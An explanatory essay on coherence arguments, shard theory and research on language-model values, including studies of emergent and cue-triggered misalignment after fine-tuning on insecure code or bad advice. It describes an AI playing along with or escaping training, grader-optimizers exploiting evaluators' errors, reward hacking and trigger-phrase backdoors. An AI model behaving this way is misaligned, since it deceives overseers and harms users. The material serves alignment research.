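Suppose an agent alternates between being hungry and being sated, and can hold either some juice or a toy. In each state it gets the value of whatever it is holding, and the juice lasts indefinitely. When hungry, it values the juice at 3 and the toy at 2. When sated, it reverses these values. A trader will swap one for the other for a fee of 0.75.

The agent starts out hungry and holding the toy. Swapping gives it 3 − 0.75, or 2.25, and keeping the toy gives it 2, so it swaps. Once it is sated, it swaps back because the same calculation applies. Each swap leaves it 0.25 better off than refusing would, but it ends each cycle with 4.5, when keeping the toy throughout would have given it 2 + 3, or 5. The trader collects 1.5 per cycle.

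Examples like this are the basis of coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices don't fit one utility function will waste resources or let others exploit it. The usual conclusion is that capable agents will come to maximise a single function. Here the agent can stop the loss just by looking ahead, because a swap made now leaves it holding the wrong thing in the next state. If it gives the next state more than a third as much weight as the present one, it will keep the toy.

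That agent has not lost either preference. If the fee falls to 0.4, it will start swapping again, because swapping every time brings 2 × 2.6, or 5.2. An agent that had come to care only about toys would refuse even a free swap. An experimenter training agents in this setting could therefore change the fee afterwards to find out whether they had learned to plan or had lost a value. We can also describe the farsighted agent as maximising one utility function, which assigns values to pairs such as "juice while hungry". The pressure has made the agent coherent in this sense, without removing either preference.

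### The case for a unified optimizer

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the link between coherence and goal-directed AI against critics such as Rohin Shah. A force toward goal-directed behavior is easier to defend than a proof of it. An agent that loses something in every cycle has a reason to change, and anyone training it has a reason to change it, but the change may be small, as it is with the toy.

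In a December 2022 essay listed in LessWrong's *Shard Theory* entry, Thane Ruthenis defended the prediction that strong agents will be "wrapper-minds", in which a general planner is wrapped around one unchanging goal. Ruthenis accepted that collections of shards are a real stage in an agent's development, but argued that if training keeps moving an agent between very different environments, any fixed set of habits will fail in some of them. The agent then needs something that generates new habits, and training will push this generator towards producing whatever earns reward. The agent will also sometimes be short of resources, and effort spent on other interests will then reduce its reward, so training will gradually remove those interests. Ruthenis expected agents to move in this direction but not always to get all the way, and thought people might have stopped halfway.

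In the discussion, a critic distinguished an agent's structure from the content of its goal. An agent that understood its training but cared about something else entirely could play along and earn as much reward as a reward-pursuer, so the two could not be distinguished by their reward. An agent could also avoid further updates by ceasing to explore or by escaping from training. The claim that "sufficiently diverse" training produces a reward-pursuer is true by definition if that phrase means training that produces one. Even the process that generates new habits could be contextual, for example a tendency to look for a way back to familiar ground whenever a situation seems strange.

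The second half of Ruthenis's argument also depends on how often an interest keeps the agent from getting reward. Training pushes strongly against an interest that does so in one episode out of ten, but hardly at all against one that does so in one out of a million. The rarer kind may disappear only if training lasts long enough.

In *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (January 2023), published by the alignment company Conjecture, Beren Millidge accepted that planning agents need a function that scores possible futures but denied that it would be fixed. Millidge imagined writing this function for an AI whose goal is paperclips. If the function scores what the AI sees, the AI will keep looking at the paperclips it has, because looking away to make more lowers the score. If it scores the AI's internal picture of the world, the function can stop working when that picture changes, like the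 rule that counted atoms for the diamond maximizer. Millidge concluded that the AI will have to learn what to value from examples, and that later experience can alter what it has learned, "for good or for ill".

Millidge also thought coherence arguments leave out the limits on computation. Keeping preferences consistent over every possible situation takes an enormous amount of it, and so does finding a series of trades that would exploit a small inconsistency. An agent can easily protect itself by refusing to deal with anyone it keeps losing to. A planner that searches hard for high scores will also find plans that its learned function scores too highly, and Millidge expected this to cause erratic behaviour rather than steady pursuit of an alien goal. On this account, a capable agent is unified at any one moment because a single function ranks its plans, but that function can contain many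 values and can change.

### A committee signs a contract

Wentworth's committees with vetoes seemed to show that an agent could avoid exploitation without a utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a committee would vote to dissolve itself. In their example, David and John share a pizza, and someone occasionally offers them a different one, which they accept only if both prefer it. Both like sausage most and plain cheese least. David rates anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1, while John rates pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1.

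John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they can agree to give up these vetoes. The committee then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete order of preference.

If offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, this agreement is bad for David. They can fix this by choosing at random which vetoes to drop, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes have pepperoni instead of mushroom. If this happens in a tenth of cases, each man's expected utility rises by 0.1.

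Wentworth and Lorell admit several weaknesses in their argument. The two men in their example think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they accept or refuse a pizza. If the men expected different offers, they might fail to agree on a contract because no set of probabilities suited them both. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that the argument covers only this short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow other rules. The dispute bears on a proposal by Elliott Thornley that incomplete preferences might make an AI willing to be shut down. Wentworth and Lorell think such an AI would tend to complete its preferences and lose that willingness.

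A reflexive shard can't sign a contract, for the enforcement reasons given earlier. But Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could adjust the preferences beforehand, so no shard would need to promise anything. A stronger reason to doubt that values merge comes from financial markets, the example that first interested them. Traders write a great many contracts, yet most economists deny that a typical market behaves like a single agent with one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell reply that there is then money to be made by arranging the missing contracts. If they are right, that incentive has existed for a long time without turning markets into a single agent.

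The contract also doesn't change either man's tastes, so David still likes anchovy best. The committee is coherent because it has agreed on how to trade off his tastes against John's, but it still contains two sets of values.

### The case against

The forum user DragonGod argued in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (March 2023) that no human or other animal is a strongly coherent agent, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce one. DragonGod's strongly coherent agent is roughly what Ruthenis called a wrapper-mind, an agent that maximises expected utility for fixed ends. People's preferences change over time and become stronger or weaker with context, and DragonGod thought this flexibility might be part of general intelligence.

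The evidence from people is less decisive than it seems. Someone who expects capable agents to end up with one goal can reply that human values already are one very complicated goal, which people pursue badly because they have little time and poor access to their own minds. They can add that an AI able to inspect and edit itself might pursue its goal more consistently. This reply is hard to refute by observing people, but for the same reason human behaviour gives it little support.

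In his interview with Filan, Pope doubted that any process exists for pointing an AI at an arbitrary goal. GPT-4 was trained to minimise its errors in predicting text, but he said this was not one of its goals, whatever those were. The orthogonality thesis says that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and he thought people had arrived at it by introspection, without knowing how deep learning behaves.

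Pope divides human values into the plans that come to mind and the preferences that rank them. Someone who wants their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. He suggests that people treat some preferences as their real values because other people approve of them, or because those preferences survive when people judge their preferences against one another. A programmer might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but would refuse one that made them a worse person.

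This is a mild form of consolidation, in which reflection determines which values an agent will defend without merging them into one goal. Pope's evidence from GPT-4 is of little use for predicting how far reflection could consolidate values in a more capable system, since he also described GPT-4 as much worse at introspection than a person.

After leaving OpenAI, Ngo began to develop a theory of agents as coalitions of cooperating subagents, each with some say in every decision. He had earlier argued that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs would become more systematized until they wanted something very simple. In his new work, he tries to explain how an agent can be highly capable without its goals becoming that simple.

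The main objection is that members of a coalition who bargain well will agree on fixed weights and end up as a single maximiser. Ngo thinks this is true only of idealised bargaining. Suppose two members each want as much cake as possible, and delivering cake to the first takes slightly fewer resources. A maximiser that adds up their shares will give the first member everything. A coalition in which both still have a say would be unlikely to accept that. One reply is that both members would have agreed to maximise the total before they knew who would be easier to supply, because that produces more cake on average. But the loser would have to keep the agreement afterwards.

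Another critic thought coalitions were unstable because the members might just choose a leader at random. Ngo replied that this would leave everyone much worse off than they need be, and a simple example supports this. Suppose two members divide a cake of 100 slices, and each values a share at its square root. A random leader who takes everything gives each member an expected value of 5, while an even split gives each about 7.1. But a unified agent that maximised the sum of the two values would also split the cake evenly, so the example doesn't distinguish such an agent from a coalition. The critic also complained that the theory needs much more mathematical structure, and that complaint still stands.

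### Steady errors and messy ones

If capable agents tend towards one goal, their failures should increasingly look like the competent pursuit of something unintended. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory of misalignment, which instead predicts that more intelligent systems will behave less coherently. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a small survey he ran to test this with 14 friends who had academic backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals, famous people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among the biological entities, higher intelligence rankings correlated strongly with lower coherence rankings.

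Sohl-Dickstein cautioned that the survey collects the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. Its rankings also can't distinguish an agent that trades off many values well from one that works against itself, which matters for shard theory. An ant looks coherent because it does only a few things, while an observer may mistake a person's pursuit of a job, a family and a religion for confusion.

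Incoherence would not necessarily make AI safe. One reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory* pointed out that people often sabotage themselves, while gorillas and trees don't, yet people control the fate of both. The same reader thought an incoherent superintelligence would be harder to align. However, a forum commenter suggested defining general competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence. Companies train AIs to get things done, so they select for this competence, and a brilliant system that kept undoing its own work would not last long in training. This is a good reason to expect AIs to be coherent enough for the tasks they are trained on, but that may require much less than one fixed goal.

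An experimenter can examine a language model's failures without human judges by giving it the same task many times and splitting its average squared error into bias and variance. Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, all from variance. The first looks like an agent steadily pursuing the wrong thing, while the second looks incoherent.

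The second model might be less messy than it appears. If it gives 7 whenever the question is worded one way and 13 whenever it is worded another, then it is consistent within each wording and all of its error there is bias. The agent with the juice and the toy would also look erratic to someone who recorded its choices but not its hunger, and the mouse in the maze looked erratic until researchers measured the distances to the cheese and the corner. A high share of variance in an agent's error is therefore evidence against a single fixed goal, but to distinguish contextual values from noise, the experimenter has to vary the context and check whether the scatter becomes predictable.

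## 2025 to 2026: do language models have context-dependent values?

The maze-solving network started with random parameters, so reward shaped everything it came to pursue. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then adjust it in post-training, partly by rewarding the replies they prefer. Before it receives any reward, the model can already write like a nurse, a forum troll or a film villain.

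Shard theory predicts little about dispositions that come from pretraining, because Pope and Turner define a shard by the rewards that formed it. But it does predict that later rewards will change a model's behavior most on inputs similar to the ones it was rewarded on. If trainers reward a model for flattering people who show it their poems, flattery should increase most for poems, less for business plans, and hardly at all in answers about chemistry. How quickly the effect should fade as inputs become less similar depends on which internal features both kinds of input activate, and the theory doesn't specify those.

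Finding that a model's values vary with context would not be enough to confirm the prediction. A model that has learned to predict both tabloids and academic journals will express different opinions in the two styles, even without reinforcement learning.

It also matters what varies. A model may state different preferences when asked the same question in different ways, or act differently on different tasks. Or separate parts of the network may drive its behavior in different contexts, so that an experimenter could disable one part and leave the others working. Each of these can occur without the others. For example, a salesman who tells every customer that he supports their football team gives inconsistent answers but has one constant aim.

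### Choosing between two outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large language models already have coherent value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and fitted the formula

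P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has a utility of 1.5, y has 0.8, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples had circular preferences, like those among tea, coffee and cocoa, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

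Nearly all of this evidence comes from models' answers. Choosing a painting in an imaginary fire is closer to behaviour than picking A or B, but the model still only gives an answer. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. As with the maze network's information about distant cheese, the model might not use this information when it chooses.

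This consistency seems to be only weak evidence against a theory of many context-dependent values, because the test hardly varied the context. Every question had the same short format, so a shard theorist would expect much the same shards to be active throughout.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across model families, which is harder for shard theory to explain. Developers reward their models differently, so if values come from rewards, we would expect the models' values to differ. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learned from much the same text. A shard theorist can reply that the developers all reward similar conduct, such as politeness and refusing to help with crimes. The study can't separate these explanations.

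### Changing the wording and changing the task

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much models' stated values depend on how a question is asked. They gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. All five models changed some of their answers significantly. The average shift was often larger than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when models are allowed to say they are indifferent.

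These shifts weaken the claim that stated values are stable, but they don't support shard theory, because nobody has proposed that reward forms different values for ascending and descending scales. They are better described as noise.

A further test is whether a model's preferences respond sensibly when an option improves. For *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took statements from Mazeika's list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, versions of a statement about a medical treatment might range from brief relief to a complete cure. The researchers discarded versions that another model could not reliably put in order, which left 100 "ladders", and compared every remaining version with 30 fixed statements. A model passes if it never chooses a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

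| Model | Passes without reasoning first | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so coherence did not rise steadily with scale within this family. Letting the model reason first helped more than making it larger. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, but lenient because a model that always picks the ladder statement passes even if it barely distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Failing the test shows only inconsistency, and that inconsistency would have to depend on context to support shard theory.

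In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' values depend on context. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sometimes they posed the choice on its own, and sometimes the model had to make it while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

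In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" and being more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices between every pair of tasks and found significant differences in 37 per cent of these comparisons. For one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 37 per cent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent.

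In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes from Mazeika's list. The ranking hardly changed from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96, since a model that prefers curing a disease to receiving $100 does so in any kind of writing. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another also varied, and for a typical pair the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

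The 2.47 figure overstates the typical change, because the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest. On average, the rates for two tasks differed by a factor of 1.55. The rates also become unstable when an outcome's utility is near zero, which probably explains some of the much larger ratios. Even so, the comparison with rewording makes it hard to dismiss the whole effect as noise.

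*LLMs Contain Multitudes* also provides some evidence on whether values merge as agents become more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest Llama model the least. With only five models, this is weak evidence against the idea that capability alone makes preferences uniform.

Trhlik and colleagues trace the pattern to pretraining, because it appeared in models from three countries and often ran in the same direction. For instance, all five models became more favourable to the Global South when writing a video script. These findings support the idea that models have context-dependent values, but undermine the claim that reward produced them. The study also did not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. The second could change the output without the first, just as a ghostwriter can choose different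 examples for a tabloid and a school textbook while holding the same views.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined the values that a language model expresses in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. This evidence is closer to behaviour than answers to artificial questions are, because the model is doing something for someone. But users choose the subject, so a model may express patience in one conversation and rigour in another only because one person was grieving and the other was checking a proof. To test for separate values, a researcher would have to keep the decision the same and vary only the context.

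### Insecure code and a malicious assistant

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The result is hard to explain if training changes behavior mainly in situations like the training examples. On that view, a shard formed by writing insecure code should activate when someone asks for code. At most, it might spread to other technical work, where a careless answer could go unnoticed.

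Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly malicious. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Fine-tuning on good advice had no such effect.

Betley's model had learned by imitating examples, which shard theorists might not count as reinforcement. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement, rewarding it for incorrect answers in one narrow subject. It too became misaligned in unrelated conversations, and more so if it had never had safety training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward is a single number, which gives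 the model far less information than a set of malicious answers would. They infer that the model already had some representation of malicious conduct that reinforcement could easily draw on.

The update rule for the baby and the juice can show how training in one context changes behavior in others. Suppose a network decides whether to give a harmful answer by adding up weighted inputs. One input has size 1 and is active only during coding. Another has size 3 and is active in every conversation, because it represents the character the model is playing. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the weight's effect on the total is also proportional to that input, so the character input contributes nine times as much to the change as the coding input. If training on insecure code raises the total by 3, the coding input contributes 0.3 and the character input contributes 2.7.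 In a conversation about cooking, the coding input is inactive, but the total is still 2.7 higher than before training.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports the idea that the broad change is easier to learn. Models could learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. A shard theorist can explain this as ordinary credit assignment with an unusually wide context. But experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect, and an explanation given after the result is weaker support for shard theory than a prediction would have been.

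### One character behind many answers

Several researchers now attribute emergent misalignment to a change in the model's character. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of people and fictional beings, and that post-training selects and refines one, the assistant. For any training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so on this account, training on such programs makes the assistant more malicious in general.

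The persona model accounts for some odd results that have nothing to do with malice. One model that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. No reward or training example taught it anything about the number of states. The two habits go together because the same people had both. Shard theory would connect habits rewarded together, whereas the persona model connects habits that occur together in text.

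The persona model also explains why the wording of a training prompt matters. If the user asks for insecure code, the same flawed program is no longer evidence of malice, and a model trained on these examples does not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Azarbal and Gillioz's experiment also fits this explanation, since deleting the prompt that encouraged hacking changed what the model learned from honest answers. Shard theorists can explain the effect of wording too, because the prompt affects which computations are active when the training signal arrives.

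Marks and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about a model's stated goals. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a "secret goal", the model went on to write that its goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. The model had apparently taken it from stories about dangerous AIs.

The best evidence that a character variable exists inside the network comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misconduct.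 Anthropic's *persona vectors* are similar patterns of activity that control character traits. Unlike the surveys, these experiments examine mechanisms, and the mechanisms they found are shared across topics.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, describing character as a hidden variable that controls how a model responds across tasks. They fine-tuned two smaller models on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers or cars, written in an evil, flattering or fabricating manner. The manner carried over to other subjects, and training on the evil answers left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged. Training on merely incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in these models, although it had caused misalignment in GPT-4o. This was an easier test than Betley's, however, because the researchers had instructed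 a model to act out the chosen character when writing the training answers. Thousands of evil replies about health display the character directly, whereas Betley's training data contained only flawed programs.

It is also unclear how much of a model's behavior its character explains, and Marks and colleagues are unsure too. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Betley's collaborator Owain Evans, suggests that reward hacking may reflect a motivation to earn reward that is not fully part of the assistant's persona. If so, the character would come mainly from text and other tendencies from reward, and shard theory might describe those tendencies better than it describes the character.

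### Misalignment that waits for a cue

The broad change can depend on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it gave some when the questions had a maritime theme. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to a user who was bored on a road trip.

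They saw a much larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like a coding task without changing the question.

| Training data and test prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% insecure code, ordinary prompt | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% insecure code, Python format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
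| 90% insecure code, Python format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Shard theorists would expect the ordinary conversations to have this effect. The helpful answers in them separate the coding context from the assistant's general character, as the punished grab separated the adult from the juice, so the network can learn to tie the bad conduct to features that only coding prompts have. When all the training examples are bad code, nothing separates the two.

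But the cue still affects a broad range of behavior. The Python format brings out misaligned answers to questions about wishes and making money, as well as flaws in programs. Dubiński and colleagues call the result a "conditional persona". Su and colleagues deliberately produced something similar by training on 500 malicious replies that followed a trigger phrase and 500 harmless ones without it. The malicious manner then appeared almost only after the trigger. These models seem to have learned a whole character that appears mainly in certain contexts, rather than a local habit or a character that stays the same everywhere.

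The cues can be superficial. After inoculation prompting, models stayed well behaved on ordinary questions, but the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, and so could a prompt of similar form with the opposite meaning. Standard tests can therefore be misleading. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples, and the models still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code.

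Other researchers doubt that the phenomenon is as robust as the character explanation requires. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The same paper found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, which is in tension with Wang's toxic persona feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and considers it still contested why narrow training has such broad effects.

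*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reconciliation. The misalignment was broad but uneven, and a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The training also shifted activity in similar directions on training and test prompts, as we would expect from a shared variable. How strongly the shared change affects an answer therefore seems to depend partly on what the model had learned before.

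### What would count as finding a shard?

Wang's toxic persona feature influences decisions, and rewarding a model for bad advice can lead to the behavior the feature controls. But the feature came from an autoencoder trained on pretraining text, so the model probably had it before any reward. It is therefore not a shard by Pope and Turner's definition, although reinforcement may have turned it into one by connecting it to new situations. It would count as a shard under LessWrong's looser definition, which doesn't require a history of reward. If shard theorists accept that definition, they give up the claim that a history of reward explains where the value came from.

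A stricter search could train one language model with two cues, such as a mention of the sea and Python formatting. Researchers would reward harmful advice only when one of the cues appears, and good advice otherwise. They would then need to find internal changes that came from the training, switch on with a cue, and affect what the model does in a task as well as what it says about its preferences. To identify which changes the cues caused, they would compare the model with copies trained with the same rewards but no connection between cue and reward.

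The informative test would be to disable only the mechanism found for the sea setting. If the model then behaved well at sea but still misbehaved when asked for Python, it would contain two contextual influences that reward had created separately. If weakening the toxic persona feature stopped the misconduct in both settings, the model would have one malicious character that either setting could trigger. The two triggers might still count as small shards, but once either was active, most of the model's behavior would come from a character it had learned from text.

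## 2022 to 2026: does the theory make alignment easier?

If rewarding a language model for bad advice can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, trainers who understood how this happens might be able to produce kindness the same way. Turner and Pope thought so, and in 2022 and 2023 they were more hopeful about alignment than many of their colleagues. They argued that other researchers had made alignment harder than it needs to be, and that humans are an example of an easier route.

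### Copying the process that formed human values

In his interview with Filan, Pope compared two ways of reproducing a classical painting. A camera and a printer will match its colours more exactly than a human copyist can. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, the copyist will come closer, because copyists also use brushes and paint. Pope thinks human values are like the painting, because nobody can list everything that matters in them. He therefore wants to train AI by a process as close as possible to the one that forms values in people.

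Pope thought that brains and language models already learn in similar ways, mostly by prediction and only a little by reinforcement. People receive reinforcement throughout life, whereas a language model usually receives it at the end of training, so Pope welcomed a new method that mixed human preferences into pretraining. But reproducing how people form values would require the right rewards as well as the right learning algorithm, and Byrnes doubts that anyone yet knows what the brain's reward circuits respond to.

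Turner made a related argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (December 2022). A soldier who throws himself on a grenade acts out of loyalty to his friends, which earlier rewards formed, and not to trigger his reward circuits. In the usual vocabulary, this is a failure of inner alignment, because the soldier doesn't pursue what his rewards measured. Turner says the same of altruism and love of family. He argues that human values have only ever arisen through such failures, so researchers who try to prevent them all are ruling out the only process known to produce such values.

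As an example of the alternative, he describes a woman with chronic pain whose doctors implanted an electrode in her brain and gave her a button to control the current. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that for two years she neglected her family and her own hygiene, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust it.

Turner guessed that the human case was worth about one bit of evidence against the usual approach, which doubles the odds against it. Someone who thought the two approaches equally promising would lower the usual one from 50 to 33 per cent. Even this may be too much, because we call values human-compatible when they resemble our own, so whatever process formed ours would look like the only one that had ever worked. The soldier shows that a learner can come to care about something other than reward, but a learner with different rewards and a different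 upbringing might care about things that are no use to anyone.

### Working for the verdict

Much of Turner's essay is about a strategy Christiano described, in which researchers solve outer and then inner alignment so completely that the AI pursues the chosen objective and nothing else. Turner thinks the resulting AI would not care about what the researchers wanted. Suppose the objective is the number of diamonds that a clever person would expect from a plan. The AI then tries to get a high estimate, and making diamonds is only one way to do that. Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimizer.

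Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who can choose what her son cares about. If the son cares about working hard, he may sometimes be wrong about whether he is doing so, but he has no reason to look for ways to deceive himself. If he cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, he benefits from anything that fools her. Turner also imagines two fanatics, one for pink diamonds and one for white. He expects both to keep making diamonds if they become superintelligent, whereas an agent that wants high estimates would probably make none.

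The risk grows with the number of plans the agent compares. Suppose one possible plan in a million makes the clever person wildly overestimate the diamonds. An agent that considers three random plans has about three chances in a million of finding one. An agent that considers ten million has about a 99.995 per cent chance, and will choose such a plan because it has the highest estimate. Turner was 95 per cent confident that any such objective would contain errors of this kind. He pointed out that researchers had failed to write a safe objective even for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

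Some critics doubted that his alternative avoids the problem. A capable agent doesn't propose plans at random. If it has learned to propose plans that score well, perhaps one in ten will exploit an error in the scoring, and the chance of finding at least one among three plans is 27 per cent. An agent that values diamonds directly also relies on a learned concept of diamonds, which can be wrong. One critic added that the agent might consider a plan ingenious even if its programmers would say it exploits that concept.

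Turner's distinction is still useful because it identifies the son trainers should want, the one who cares about working hard. But it doesn't explain how to produce him, and a mother who can only observe behaviour may not be able to tell which son she has. Turner accepts that the distinction matters less in chess, where the rules define winning exactly and trainers can safely reward a program for it.

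### How far do trainers control what an AI learns?

Instead of the two-part problem, Turner asks which rewards, in which order, will form the values we want. Like Pope, he compares reward to a chisel, and adds that a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. He also thinks the rewards matter little late in training, since a superintelligent AI could switch off its own learning. Trainers should therefore focus on the early and middle stages, when the AI is also easier to supervise.

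Pope defended a similar view in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (March 2023), his reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Yudkowsky often cites people's liking for ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved, as a warning about what selection can produce. Pope answered that people want ice cream because they have eaten it and their reward circuits responded, so someone who never received that reward would not be drawn to it in the same way. He concluded that the lesson for AI is "don’t reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

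Evolution could not follow this advice, because it built the reward circuits in advance and could not withhold a particular reward. AI trainers can inspect an answer before they reward it. But Pope conceded that this is not easy, since many methods score answers with a learned model whose exact behaviour its makers don't know. A commenter argued that trainers lose their advantage once an AI leaves the training environment and keeps learning, because they choose only the mechanism that hands out rewards, as evolution did. Another replied that, instead of learning in the field, an AI could record whatever surprised it, and its developers could use those records to improve a simulator and retrain it there.

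That precaution deals with unchecked rewards, but not with Byrnes's concern, which is bad actions that look good to the person checking them.

In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, Steiner also identified a timing problem. According to shard theorists, an agent begins to protect its values once it understands how training changes them. If this happens too early, the agent will preserve crude goals from early training, and if it happens too late, the agent will already have begun to exploit mistakes in the reward. Trainers would have to predict when the change was coming and be able to delay or hasten it. The difficulty of the training tasks matters too. Steiner imagined someone who learns chess only by playing a very strong program and is rewarded for each captured piece. That person will learn to grab pieces and lose.

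Turner answered that values might form so reliably that the obvious choices work, so alignment could succeed without anyone knowing beforehand that it would. Steiner agreed this was possible but asked how trainers could learn it in advance. He added that a process is robust only to some range of choices, and that people who think about the problem in the wrong terms may choose outside that range. Both may be right, but a company deciding whether to train a very capable system needs an answer to Steiner's question.

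### Kindness without equals

One commenter on "The shard theory of human values" thought that people develop cooperative values because they live among others who can reward and punish them. A person who cheats friends loses them, but an AI far more powerful than anyone around it would face no such correction. Another participant replied that trainers have the advantage because they control all of the AI's rewards, while no society controls all of its members' rewards. Turner added that other people's approval matters only because it produces reward in the brain, so trainers could supply suitable rewards without being the AI's equals.

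The reply holds while the trainers are in charge, but it leaves open how the AI would behave once it no longer depended on them. People vary enormously in how they treat those who cannot retaliate. The capable sociopaths Byrnes mentions grow up in the same societies as everyone else, so feedback from equals isn't enough even for people.

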